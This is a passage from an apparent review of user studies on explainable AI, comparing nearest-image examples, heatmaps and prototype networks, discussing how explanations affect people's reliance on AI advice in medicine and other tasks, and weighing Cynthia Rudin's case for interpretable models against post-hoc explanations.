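On ImageNet, nearest images were significantly better than Grad-CAM and the main-object heatmap. The nearest images often made an error obvious, because the real members of the predicted class looked different from the photograph. A heatmap usually highlighted the main object whether the label was right or wrong.

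On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate when they saw nearest images or Extremal Perturbation than when they saw the confidence score alone. When the classifier confused two similar breeds, the nearest images showed dogs that most people couldn't tell from the one in the photograph. The adversarial images caused the difference in accuracy. On ordinary photographs of dogs, weighted to match the original dataset, people who saw nearest images were right 82.9 percent of the time, compared with 81.1 percent for an automatic rule that accepted labels above a confidence cut-off.

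Two thirds of the labels in the main test were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67 percent of the time. No group was that accurate on dogs. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 researchers with relevant expertise. The six who saw nearest images averaged 76.7 percent and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0 percent, but both groups were small.

Nearest images can improve such judgements without revealing how the classifier works, because a viewer only has to compare the photograph with real examples of the predicted class, as a birdwatcher would with a field guide.

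For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. Two of the four methods they tested, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, use prototypes. ProtoTree is a decision tree that checks at each step whether the image contains a certain prototype. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2 percent of the correct predictions and 53.6 percent of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0 and 62.8 percent.

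Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as support for what one has been told. But they had no comparison group without explanations. They hid the species names to prevent people from relying on prior knowledge, so people would have had nothing to judge without an explanation. The study shows that people often believe wrong predictions that come with prototypes, but not that the prototypes raised their confidence.

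In a second task, participants had to pick the correct prediction from four, each shown with its explanation, so they couldn't just agree with everything. They were right 54.5 percent of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8 percent with ProtoTree, compared with 25 percent for guessing. These figures cover only images that the model had classified correctly. Participants' ratings of how similar two patches looked had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06), which fits the earlier finding that networks' similarity scores differ from people's judgments.

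*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the design doesn't follow how such models work, because it hides the similarity scores and sorts the prototypes by class. It also objects that the design asks for finer ratings than people can give reliably. A fuller explanation might have helped, but it would have been harder to read. In pilot tests, the complete ProtoTree, with 511 decision nodes, overwhelmed participants.

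### Reliance on AI advice

Later research studies reliance, or how far people act on a model's output. Reliance is appropriate if people follow correct outputs and overrule wrong ones. To measure what an explanation adds, researchers must separate its effect from that of the output. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does this by showing the prediction and the explanation at different stages of the same decision. It concludes that the best form of support depends on the task, as the results for ImageNet and dog breeds had already suggested.

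The same issue arises with language models. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which 77 physicians received a language model's advice and 24 received none. The advice came in one of three formats: the model's standard output, a list of possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. A comparison with the physicians who received no advice measures the combined value of the advice and its format. Measuring what the reasoning adds requires a comparison with the standard output.

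*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) used a language model to explain some of the cues, such as the word "Chicago", that another model uses to detect fake reviews. Participants who saw only the highlighted words either ignored them or invented reasons that had nothing to do with the model. Those who also saw descriptions of the language patterns that might lie behind the words relied on the predictions more selectively. However, they tended to accept the descriptions that matched their own rules of thumb, so more selective reliance isn't necessarily more accurate.

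The medical evidence is more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found improved diagnosis in 23 of 34 studies and no significant change in four. In one study, explanations by example raised accuracy from 78.8 to 80.9 percent. In another, AI assistance that included heatmaps raised accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis from 82.5 to 88.5 percent.

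The second figure includes the benefit of the AI's predictions. In one of the reviewed studies, with 35 neurosurgeons, the predictions produced the improvement and the explanations added no significant benefit. Counting positive studies also gives a small study as much weight as a large one, and researchers may be less likely to publish null results. The review is therefore weaker evidence than a meta-analysis that pools effect sizes.

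*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. One of the 11 varied whether the AI's recommendations were correct, and clinicians who saw explanations were better than those who saw none at accepting the right recommendations and rejecting the wrong ones. But three of the 11 also reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when the explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

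The later studies confirm that the benefit of explanations depends on the task and that the prediction can matter more than its explanation. They also provide stronger evidence than the earlier experiments that explanations can improve experts' decisions.

### Preference, trust and accuracy

People's opinions of explanations do not reliably predict how much the explanations help them. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. On the income data, the four explanations combined scored 5.1, second only to LIME, but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. Prototypes had the lowest rating on that data (4.2), although they did best on the counterfactual test overall. For individual answers on the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the researchers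 found no clear link between ratings and accuracy.

Participants in the HIVE studies valued explanations highly, even though the explanations had often failed to help them identify errors. They would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones. Their ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 after they learned their scores.

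Poché and colleagues cite user studies in which people generally found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation. But Nguyen and colleagues' results on dog breeds show that a convincing example of the wrong breed can lead people to accept a wrong label.

Trust is also a different outcome from performance. In the review of medical imaging, explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. More trust is an improvement only where the AI deserves it, and in the husky study the improvement was a fall in trust. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured trust, reliance and performance separately when ten sonographers used a prototype-based model to estimate the age of a pregnancy. All three varied between clinicians, so an average can hide people whom an explanation doesn't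 help. Sun similarly records both how often people use an AI system's predictions and how willing they say they are to rely on it.

### The dispute over high-stakes decisions

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models, whose computations they can understand directly, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Rudin writes that a completely faithful post-hoc explanation "would equal the original model", so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. Rudin also objects that heatmaps show which part of an image a network uses, but not what the network does with it.

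The first argument is sound for explanations of a whole model. A local explanation, such as a rule with perfect precision, can be exactly right about one region without reproducing the rest of the model. But users of a black-box model usually can't tell where such a region ends, so the concern remains in practice.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning but argues that they can still be useful. It compares them to human experts' explanations, which people rely on even though they often don't match the process that produced the experts' judgements. It also compares them to idealised scientific models, which are false but still help scientists learn. Both comparisons show that an inexact explanation can be useful, but a doctor looking at a heatmap, unlike a scientist using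 an idealised model, usually doesn't know where it is inaccurate.

Hatherley and colleagues' evidence from experiments is stronger. They cite a 2024 study by Senoner and co-workers in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher with heatmaps than with the black-box system alone. With heatmaps, the radiologists were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. They also cite work by Wang and Yin (2021), in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would respond to changes in the input. Hatherley and colleagues don't expect explanations alone to solve the problem, and recommend combining them with information about how developers built the system, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail.

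Ribeiro and colleagues also argue that interpretable models can be less flexible or less accurate, and that a linear model with five to ten features is unsuitable for text. Rudin denies that a loss of accuracy is inevitable, especially for tabular data with meaningful features.

Making a model interpretable by design doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. Participants in the HIVE studies believed more than half of the wrong predictions made by ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped to develop. They also answered 86.5 percent of questions about a simple decision tree correctly but did no better than chance at judging ProtoTree's predictions. They could read the structure of the tree but not the network's judgements of similarity. These results support Rudin's case for models that are readable throughout, such as a short list of rules, more than they support prototype networks.

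The dispute is partly about different goals. A hospital that wants to miss fewer lesions can test whether heatmaps help its radiologists and use them if they do, even if the heatmaps describe the model imperfectly. But a rejected loan applicant who wants to know whether the lender's model used their age needs an explanation that names the right features, not better team accuracy. For tabular credit data, a readable model is often a realistic way to provide that explanation.
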